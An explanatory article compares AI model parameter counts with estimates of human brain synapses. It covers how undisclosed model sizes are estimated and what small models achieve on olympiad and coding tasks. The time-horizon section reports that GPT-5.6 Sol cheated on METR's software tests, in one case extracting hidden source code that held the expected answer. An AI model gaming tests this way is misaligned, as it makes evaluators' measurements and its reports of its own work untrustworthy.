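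Memory is another limit. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists Ergo's files at 2.22 terabytes for the version that stores each parameter in 16 bits (two bytes) and 626 gigabytes for the version that uses mostly 4 bits. A running model's parameters normally sit in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and attached to the processor. An Nvidia B300 processor has 288 gigabytes of it. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes and needs at least five of these processors. A model with 3e14 parameters would take up 150 terabytes and need more than 500, even without room for the text users send.

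These limits are tighter in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce. MiniMax named it as the biggest constraint on M4, according to Mediasat. The Huawei processor that M4 runs on has half as much of this memory as Nvidia's. In response, MiniMax's engineers kept the model's 2.74 trillion parameters but shrank the temporary data it stores about each token it has read, and moved most of that data to ordinary solid-state drives.

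A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total size can grow a great deal while the computation per token stays almost the same. This is probably the main reason published totals began growing again in 2025. Memory still limits the total, because the developer has to pay for enough of it to store every parameter, including those a token does not use.

### What changes if only active parameters count

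By active parameters, published models have hardly grown since 2020. Kimi K3 has 104 billion, 40% fewer than GPT-3, and the largest count in the table belongs to PaLM, from 2022. The gap to 3e14 is wider than it was for GPT-3:

| Model | Times below 3e14, total parameters | Times below 3e14, active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| PaLM | 560 | 560 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 450 | 8,100 |
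| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 190 | 6,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 110 | 2,900 |
| MiniMax M4 | 110 | 4,500 |

There is no growth rate to extend here, since a line from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 slopes downwards.

Active parameters are the better comparison with Cotra's figure, because she derived it from computation. At two FLOP per active parameter, Kimi K3 does about 2e11 FLOP per pass. That is 0.07 FLOP for each of its 2.8 trillion total parameters, far below her range of 1 to 100. At five tokens a second, it does about 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly 10,000 times less than her central estimate of 1e16. If Moonshot scaled up the same design to match that estimate, the model would have about 3e16 total parameters, a hundred times Cotra's figure.

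Total parameters are arguably the better match for synapses. A synapse stores its weight whether or not a spike arrives, and Carlsmith estimates that an average synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Similarly, when Kimi K3 reads five tokens a second, it uses at most 520 billion of its parameters, or 19%, in any one second. The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has total parameters.

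## How the sizes of undisclosed models are estimated

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 secret, so comparing these models with the brain requires estimating their sizes first. Outsiders have three kinds of evidence: what insiders and executives say, how fast and cheaply a company serves the model, and how many obscure facts the model can reproduce. The estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, which is tolerable here because the gap to Cotra's figure is around a factor of 100.

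### Leaks and executives' remarks

A month after GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, people guessed at it. Karhade (2023), in *GPT-4*, mentions claims that the model had 100 trillion parameters, which would equal the low estimate for the number of synapses in a human brain.

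An estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 replaced these guesses. According to Karhade, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed on 20 June 2023 that GPT-4 was eight models in one. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave a more detailed account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They credited "many sources" without naming any and kept the specifics for paying subscribers, but the details reached Twitter and Pastebin within a day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them as about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

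These numbers are consistent. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters make 1.776 trillion, which leaves about 24 billion of the 1.8 trillion total for the parts that every token uses. With two experts active per token, the active count would be about 246 billion, roughly a seventh of the total. Patel and Wong also calculated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would be too slow even on Nvidia's H100s, while OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s for $0.06 per thousand tokens. This supports the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, but it doesn't establish the model's total parameter count.

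Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later showed a slide that listed a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* notes that many people took this to be GPT-4, and that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the leaked figure. Nvidia sells processors to OpenAI, so Huang may well know the real number, but he may also have copied the leaked one.

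The leak is probably right to within a factor of two, but no named person with direct knowledge has confirmed it. Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the number of experts. The accounts may also come from the same insider, which would make them a single source.

Elon Musk's figures for xAI's models have a clearer origin. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* traces them to Baron Capital's annual investment conference, where he had an interest in impressing investors. His figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 describes models that customers could already use, so it deserves more trust than the leak about GPT-4. Grok 5 was still in training, so the 6 trillion figure is better read as a plan.

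### Serving speed and price

A processor has to read a model's parameters from memory every time it generates a token, so anyone who knows the memory's speed and how many tokens a second the model produces can calculate the model's maximum size. Patel and Wong used this method in 2023, assuming that a model must produce 33 tokens a second to keep up with the fastest readers. They found that a server with eight H100 processors could reach that speed only for models of up to about 300 billion parameters.

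GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, is a good worked example. Erdil recorded that OpenAI served the model's November 2024 version at 100 to 150 tokens a second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens. He based his cost estimates on Nvidia's H200 processor at $3 an hour. Nvidia rates the H200's memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes a second from memory.

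1. At 100 tokens a second, the server can read at most 384 gigabytes for each token.
2. Patel and Wong assume that other work takes up as much memory traffic as the parameters do. That leaves 192 gigabytes for parameters.
3. If each parameter takes one byte, the server can read about 1.9e11 parameters per token. For a server with a single user, this is a ceiling on the active parameters.
4. If GPT-4o has the same proportions as the leaked GPT-4, its total is about 7.3 times its active count, or 1.4e12.

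The price shows that step 4 is wrong. A user receiving 100 tokens a second pays $3.60 an hour for 360,000 tokens, while the server costs $24 an hour. OpenAI would need about seven users per server to break even, and twenty to take in three times the server's cost.

When a server handles many users at once, it processes one token from each in the same pass and reads each parameter it needs only once. If each token uses two of 16 experts at random, seven tokens together use about 61% of the experts, and twenty use about 93%. Dividing the 1.9e11 parameters read in each pass by these shares gives a total of about 3e11 parameters with seven users or 2e11 with twenty.

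Erdil reached a similar answer with a more detailed cost model built at Epoch AI. He judged GPT-4o to be about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or around 2e11 parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He also used the prices and speeds of other models:

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
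| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8e12 (leak) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 4e11 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 2e11 |

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the weaker of the two. Erdil says a very well optimised system might serve the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. He estimated that Sonnet was smaller because he assumed Anthropic charges well above cost, and because Sonnet did not slow down much when users sent it 100,000 tokens. If Anthropic's margin was thin, Sonnet could have been several times larger than he estimated.

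Erdil concluded from these figures that the leading models of late 2024 were close to an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4. The factor is about nine for GPT-4o and between four and five for Sonnet. He scaled down GPT-4's leaked size, so any error in the leak would put his estimates off by the same factor. Agreement between the leak and the serving-cost estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

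The method has other weak points. If OpenAI stored GPT-4o's parameters in 4 bits instead of 8, the model could be twice as large at the same speed. Spreading the model over more processors also allows a larger model at the same speed, as does having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass.

Prices are no more reliable, because they do not necessarily reflect what a model costs to run, as Epoch AI cautions in its 2026 comparison of long prompts. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 when a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. In Epoch's measurements, the wait for GPT-5.6's first token grew at an increasing rate as prompts got longer, while the Claude models behaved very differently. Someone judging size from speed alone could easily mistake such a difference in design for a difference in size.

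Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue. He gave about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought these models would arrive in the first half of 2025 and would match GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it. Open-weight models took longer to reach that size, and none passed 1.8 trillion parameters until Kimi K3 in July 2026. If Musk's figure is right, xAI's Grok 3 passed it in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing that would show whether Erdil was right about GPT-5 or Claude 4.

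### Testing how many obscure facts a model knows

The third method, from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), needs only ordinary access to a model. A network cannot work out facts such as the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so it has to store them. Because each parameter can hold only a few bits, the number of such facts a model knows sets a minimum for its size.

Li, of the company Pine AI, compiled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but 82% of those fell in the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty Li asked for, because it could only write questions it could answer. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask for the research field of a particular computer scientist. Li removed questions that a model could answer by calculation.

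He sorted the questions by testing them on six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark model that answers it correctly:

| Tier | Smallest landmark model that answers | Its parameters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 5e8 | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6e9 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 3.2e10 | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
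| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 2.35e11 | The research field of Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1e12 | The year Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | none | | The country where Tadekho Hill is |

A second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer about a researcher can earn half a point if it names the right field but includes nothing specific to that person. The tested model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

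Li ran the test on 93 open-weight models with between 1.35e8 and 1.6e12 parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their size:

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and the fitted line explains 91% of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.910). Li estimates an undisclosed model's size by solving the formula for size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826 (82.6%). Subtracting 0.242 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7e12.

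Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in score matter a lot. One percentage point, about 13 questions, changes the estimate by about 16%.

Li checked the method by leaving out each of the 93 models in turn, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing model's size. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some had much larger errors: Nvidia's Nemotron, with 70 billion parameters, was estimated at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Li's 90% band runs from about a third of each estimate to about three times it.

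For mixture-of-experts models, scores on the test correlate more strongly with total parameters than with active ones. Among the 41 such models in the calibration set, total size explains 67% of the variation in scores, and active size explains 41%. This makes sense if different experts store different facts.

The formula also has an upper limit of about 6e13 parameters, which corresponds to a perfect score. For a model at Cotra's 3e14, the line would give an impossible 111%. The line must flatten somewhere above today's models, and the formula would underestimate the size of any model on the flatter part. GPT-5.5 still has room to improve, since it answered only 67% of tier 6 and 20% of tier 7, but it already scores 95% or more on every easier tier.

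### The April version and its audit

Li first published the method in April 2026, with estimates far higher than the current ones. Thompson lists the original estimate for GPT-5.5 as about 9.7e12 parameters, with a band from 3.2e12 to 2.87e13. It came from a fit to 89 open-weight models with an R² of 0.917. The original estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 4e13. The figures circulated widely on Twitter.

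Two researchers then reran Li's code and reported in an audit on the forum LessWrong that its scoring did not match the paper's description. In that version, each wrong answer subtracted a full point. Suppose a small model got 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, got 150 wrong and declined the other 40. Its score would be (10 − 150) ÷ 200, or −70%. Li had written that he left such scores negative, but his code raised them to zero.

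This floor raised the scores of small models, which guess more often than large ones when they don't know the answer. That flattened the fitted line, so each extra point corresponded to a larger increase in size. A model that scored ten points higher than another was estimated to be 4.8 times as large with the floor and 2.3 times as large without it.

The auditors also flagged 131 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about researchers who share a name with someone else in the literature. Removing the floor and these questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7e12 to about 1.5e12, and for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4e12 to 1.1e12. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 4.7e12, but its score is inflated because the model helped to define tier 6.

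The corrected line also fit less closely. Its R² fell to 0.815, and its 90% band widened to a factor of 5.7 on either side. The auditors therefore did not offer 1.5e12 as GPT-5.5's true size. They thought the basic idea was sound, but took the drop as a sign that the estimates depend heavily on the choices behind them.

Li agreed, replying that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also posted results for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9e12 to 1.04e13, depending on the penalty, floor and calibration set used.

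### The revised estimates

In the revised paper, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't fall below zero and the floor makes no difference. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and gave the results as bands. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7e12, with a band from 1.5e12 to 1.5e13, and the estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5e12, with a band from 1.1e12 to 1.1e13. The highest estimate in the main table is 5.3e12, for GPT-5.5 Pro.

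The revision is more careful, but its estimates still depend on the choice of scoring. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, though he concedes that a small penalty fits the known models slightly better. When he tried other penalties, with and without the floor, his estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from just under 1e12 to 4.9e12, which puts his main figure of 4.7e12 near the top. A coding agent again did much of the work, and an appendix still describes the one-point penalty that the main text has dropped.

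Li fitted his line to models of known size, few of which are as large as the ones he wants to estimate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6e12, and the Kimi K2 models, at about 1e12, reach a trillion parameters. Above that, the line is an extrapolation, and Li warns that the true uncertainty is larger than his bands. Adding Kimi K3, at 2.8e12, would give the fit a useful third point in this range. Li also fitted a line only to mixture-of-experts models, which most closed models probably are. This raised the top estimates by about 18%, bringing GPT-5.5 to 5.5e12.

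The score also depends on the model's training data. Models tend to do better on facts that many documents repeat. For a sample of 78 questions, Li found a strong correlation (0.77) between the page views of the relevant English Wikipedia article and the share of models that answered correctly. A developer could raise a model's score without adding parameters by using more reference text or repeating it more often. Li therefore gives his results in "open-model-equivalent parameters". An estimate of 4.7e12 for GPT-5.5 means that it scores as well as an open-weight model of that size probably would.

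The estimates for OpenAI's models vary widely between versions: 2.0e12 for GPT-5, 6.3e11 for GPT-5.1, 1.1e12 for GPT-5.4 and 4.7e12 for GPT-5.5. Li's second test helps to show whether these are different networks by comparing their wrong answers. Two models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while two versions of one network often do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, whose estimated sizes are almost identical, gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong. The share was below 10% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and at each later step up to GPT-5.4. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained new networks, possibly of different sizes, though some of these comparisons involve as few as 11 questions.

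### Why refusals make a model look smaller

A model gets a point for each correct answer, including a lucky guess, and none for saying "I don't know", even if it does know. Training a model to be cautious therefore lowers its estimated size, and Anthropic's models are among the most cautious. When a Claude model fails to answer one of the harder questions correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 11% of the time and otherwise declines. GPT-4.1 gives a wrong answer in 98 to 99% of such cases.

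Refusals can greatly lower a model's estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in tier 5 and scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 51.1%. On Li's line, the older model would have about 1.1 trillion parameters and the newer one about 49 billion, roughly 22 times fewer. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk the model that much.

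Claude Opus 4.8's score of 61.9% gives an estimate of 2.4e11 parameters, only about a third more than GPT-3, while the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 1.3e12 when it answers without thinking. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. If he takes two points off for each wrong answer, which favours cautious models, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 5.4e11 to 1.5e12. Nobody outside Anthropic can check directly whether a model knows an answer it refuses to give.

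Thinking before answering can also change the result. Across 30 pairs of models, it added only 2.3 points on average, but it added 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes that network look about 12 times larger. That error is bigger than most Li found in his check.

### Newer models of the same size know no more facts

Li found no clear evidence that newer open-weight models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is consistent with no improvement. This finding doesn't depend on estimates of closed models, and it held up in every test the auditors tried.

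The Densing Law, a reported trend in which the size needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months, would imply a rise of 1.29 points a month. At that pace, a developer would need about 11 times fewer parameters after a year to reach the same score, compared with about 1.8 times fewer even at the top of Li's interval. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month for models of the same size.

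The auditors reran this analysis on the April data. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the landmark models, left out the thinking versions, and tried it with and without the floor. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every case. The auditors think the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, so they apply the finding only to this kind of knowledge, whereas Li presents it as a refutation of the law.

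The questions are a limitation because 43% of those in the three hardest tiers ask about computer scientists, a narrow sample of what a model might know. This distorts the finding about changes over time less than it distorts an estimate of size, provided developers did not change how much computer science they trained on.

### Where the estimates agree

Li's test can be compared with another method for a few models. He does not give estimates for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the table's estimates for them come from applying his line to their scores, 68.6% and 65.4%.

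| Model | Leak or executive | Speed and price | Li's test (90% band) | Times below 3e14, on Li's band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.8e12 | | 6.2e11 (1.9e11 to 2.0e12) | 150 to 1,500 |
| GPT-4o | | 2e11 | 3.9e11 (1.2e11 to 1.2e12) | 240 to 2,500 |
| Grok 3 | 3e12 | | 2.1e12 (6.4e11 to 6.6e12) | 45 to 470 |
| Grok 4 | 3e12 | | 2.0e12 (6.2e11 to 6.3e12) | 48 to 480 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 3.5e12 (1.1e12 to 1.1e13) | 27 to 270 |
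| GPT-5.5 | | | 4.7e12 (1.5e12 to 1.5e13) | 20 to 200 |

Where two figures exist, they differ by less than a factor of three. The match for Grok is the most useful because Musk's statement and Li's calibration are independent. GPT-4's leaked size is within Li's band, but close to the top.

Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 fits Erdil's forecast that it would be about as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger, if GPT-4 had the leaked 1.8 trillion. But Li's line puts GPT-4 at about a third of that size, which would make GPT-5 considerably larger than GPT-4.

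None of the methods gives an estimate as large as the brain. GPT-5.5 would be about 64 times smaller than Cotra's 3e14 on Li's central estimate, and 20 to 200 times smaller across his band. Even the top of the band, 1.5e13, is about seven times below the lowest common estimate of the brain's synapses. The largest underestimate Li reports for a model of known size is about tenfold, for DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking, which is much less than the 64-fold error needed for GPT-5.5 to have 3e14 parameters.

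## Which expert tasks models far below brain scale can do

Models below the brain-scale range in Karnofsky's 2021 summary of the forecast complete some tasks that take people hours. He placed GPT-3 a little below a mouse brain and expected models to come within range of the human brain if they grew another 100 to 1,000 times, which corresponds to 1.75e13 to 1.75e14 parameters. Developers might then be able to train them to do anything a person can do with about one second of thought. Kimi K3 is 16 times the size of GPT-3, and GPT-5.5 is about 27 times the size of GPT-3 on Li's central estimate and 86 times at the top of his band.

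### From seconds to hours

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, runs the model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take an expert four hours, however long the model needs.

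The table pairs the horizons that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists for successive models with the available size estimates. GPT-4's size is the leaked figure. The other two are estimates from Li's test of obscure facts, and the true sizes could be about three times smaller or larger.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Estimated total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
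| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 4 minutes | 1.8e12 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 hours | 2.0e12 (6e11 to 6e12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 1.3e12 (4e11 to 4e12) |

The horizon grew 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimated size grew by about 10% if the GPT-4 leak is right, and about threefold if one uses Li's line for both models. Growth in size therefore explains little of the increase in the horizon.

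The latest time-horizon figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little to set an upper limit. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Only five are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, which gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts, and METR considers none of these values reliable.

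Even people who follow these measurements closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

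This doesn't quite refute Karnofsky, whose sentence was about everything a person can do in one second, not just software. He also pointed out that a long task may break up into short ones, as when a model that can write a good next sentence writes an essay by repeating the step. On that view, a model with only "one-second" skills could finish an hours-long task if it chained enough steps without losing track of the task. Cotra had likewise suggested in 2020 that researchers might train a model on short reasoning steps and then combine them into long arguments. Models that think before they answer do roughly this. The horizons therefore suggest that a model's size limits the length of its tasks much less than the 2021 comparison implied.

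### Models and animals of similar size

As another check, Karnofsky compared models with animals whose brains are of similar size. He wrote that before 2020, a "large" model was roughly the size of a honeybee brain. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, looked for the most impressive things honeybees do and concluded that AI systems could probably do them with about a thousandth of the computation.

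A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses. Kimi K2 has about as many parameters, and SU-01, a mathematics model described below, has about a thirtieth as many. Models of these sizes can write software and prove theorems, which mice cannot, so by Karnofsky's rule the forecast probably overestimated the size a model needs.

Mice did not evolve to prove theorems, and a comparison on tasks that only one side was trained for can't show which makes better use of its connections. Cotra made a similar point in a footnote, where she expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new tricks to be much better than a mouse at learning them, but worse at most of what a mouse does to survive. Human experts are a better baseline because they do the same tasks as the models.

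### Olympiad mathematics with 30 billion parameters

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs for six problems. The smallest models with credible reports of gold-medal scores have 3e10 parameters, of which 3e9 are active. That is about a sixth of GPT-3's size and one ten-thousandth of Cotra's 3e14.

| Model | Total parameters | Contest | Score | Gold line | Who marked it |
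| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 3e10 | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 35 | A past gold medallist; an AI model for one problem |
| SU-01 | 3e10 | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 35 | Human experts |
| SU-01 | 3e10 | USAMO 2026 | 35 of 42 | 25 | Human experts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 5.5e11 | IMO 2026 | 30 of 42 | 29 | Official IMO graders |

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first result, from Nvidia. Jiafan He, a co-author who won gold at the 2015 IMO, marked every solution except the one to problem 2. For that problem the team used an AI grader with a reference solution, because the model's proof was a long calculation with coordinates that a person would struggle to check. The gold claim depends on that mark, since without its seven points the total would be 28, the silver line.

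The second model comes from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* by Yafu Li (not Bojie Li of the knowledge test), Zhan and colleagues (2026). It solved the same five problems as the first model and failed the same sixth. Its result on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, is more convincing: it scored 35, ten points above the gold line and equal to the best of 340 human competitors, whose median score was 6. It would still have reached the gold line if a grader had rejected one of its five complete proofs.

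Neither model took part in a contest, and the IMO 2025 problems had been public for months when the papers appeared. Both teams also trained on proofs written by the same larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so their results are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. Li, Zhan and colleagues removed contaminated problems from their training data, but outsiders cannot easily check how thoroughly they did so.

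Most of these doubts don't apply to Nemotron 3 Ultra. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes its official entry in the 2026 IMO, where it had no internet access, calculator or proof-checking software. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The model has 18 times as many parameters as the two small ones, but still only about 1/550 of 3e14. Its 55 billion active parameters are less than a third of GPT-3's.

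*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the model with the largest published size, earned full marks on the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics. To do this, it needed software that led it through many sessions of solving, reviewing, taking notes and verifying. In an ordinary coding-agent setup, the open models in the study scored below GPT-5.6 on most of the contests.

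Results in the sciences are similar but more mixed. *P1-VL* (2026) tested models with 3e10 parameters on 13 physics olympiads. The best averaged 35.0 points, between the average gold cutoff of 29.3 and the average top human score of 42.2, and reached gold in nine of the contests. In *ScienceArena* (2026), leading models beat the human winner in physics and biology. In chemistry, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not published. It scored 48.95 out of 60, and the human winner scored 57.1.

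### Programming, science questions and software

Competitive programming gives the cleanest comparison across model sizes because Yang and colleagues tested many models in the same way. They simulated the models taking part in 40 contests on Codeforces, a website that rates its human contestants much as chess federations rate players.

| Model | Total parameters | Rating | Human contestants below it |
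| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | 1.4e10 | 2004 | 97.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3e10 | 1681 | 93.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 3e10 | 2320 | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 3.5e10 | 2181 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.2e11 | 2320 | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 4.0e11 | 2350 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 6.7e11 | 2353 | 99.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1e12 | 2333 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 2590 | 99.9% |

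Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 come from the same pretrained network and are the same size, yet their ratings differ by 639 points. Kimi K2.5 has 33 times as many parameters as Nemotron-Cascade 2 and is rated 13 points higher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) estimates that the even smaller Nemotron-Cascade 14B would have placed 679th of 16,703 people in one contest, with up to eight attempts at each problem.

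The table does not show how the models differ on the hardest problems. On the hardest problems from the second quarter of 2025 in LiveCodeBench Pro, a related test, every open model in the comparison scored zero, while GPT-5.2 solved 23% and Gemini 3 Pro 8%. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how much of that lead comes from size.

Small models also reached gold-level scores in two major programming contests, using many more attempts than people get. At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, Nemotron-Cascade 2 wrote up to 2,000 candidate programs and scored 439 of 600 points. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the main contest for university teams, it solved 10 of 12 problems with up to 1,000 solutions for each, although 100 submissions were enough for eight of them.

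Knowledge-heavy tests are harder for Nemotron-Cascade 2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 76%, behind the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super at 79% and Qwen 3.5 35B at 84%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field averaged about 65% on a wider set of GPQA questions. These experts would score higher on the Diamond questions, which are mostly ones they got right.

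On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, the order is the same:

- Nemotron-Cascade 2 fixed 50%.
- Nemotron 3 Super, four times larger, fixed 61%.
- Qwen 3.5 35B fixed 69%.

A model can therefore perform at gold-medal level in mathematics but have mediocre software skills. The best of the three is again not the largest, so training seems to matter more than size within this range.

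Open models near 1e12 parameters trail the closed models by a small margin. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* places Kimi K2.6, which has 1e12 parameters, just behind the leading closed models of spring 2026. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the real gap is probably larger. Fable 5 has an estimated 1.1e12 to 1.1e13 parameters.

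### How training gets more skill from each parameter

SU-01 shows how much training can improve a model without changing its size, because its developers tested it after every stage. They began with a general reasoning model of 3e10 parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which has 6.7e11 parameters, then wrote, checked and repaired solutions to olympiad and science problems, and the developers trained the smaller model to imitate 338,000 of these texts. This combines distillation with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

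Reinforcement learning followed in two rounds. In the first, a program rewarded the model when its final answer was right. In the second, another large DeepSeek model read the whole proof and gave a reward only if the reasoning was complete. The scores below are percentages on two sets of olympiad problems, one graded only on final answers and the other on hard proofs.

| Stage | Answers | Hard proofs |
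| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 69.2 | 6.2 |
| After imitation | 59.8 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for answers | 77.2 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5 | 38.1 |
| With repeated checking and revision when used | | 49.5 |

Imitation training taught the model to write proofs but made it worse at finding answers. Training with rewards then reversed that decline in only 200 steps. By the end, the model's proof score was six times its original score, with the same number of parameters.

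To some extent, the small model is a compressed copy of a larger one, so its size understates what producing the skill required. But the DeepSeek teachers have about 6.7e11 parameters, 1/450 of Cotra's figure for the brain, so no brain-sized model was involved at any stage.

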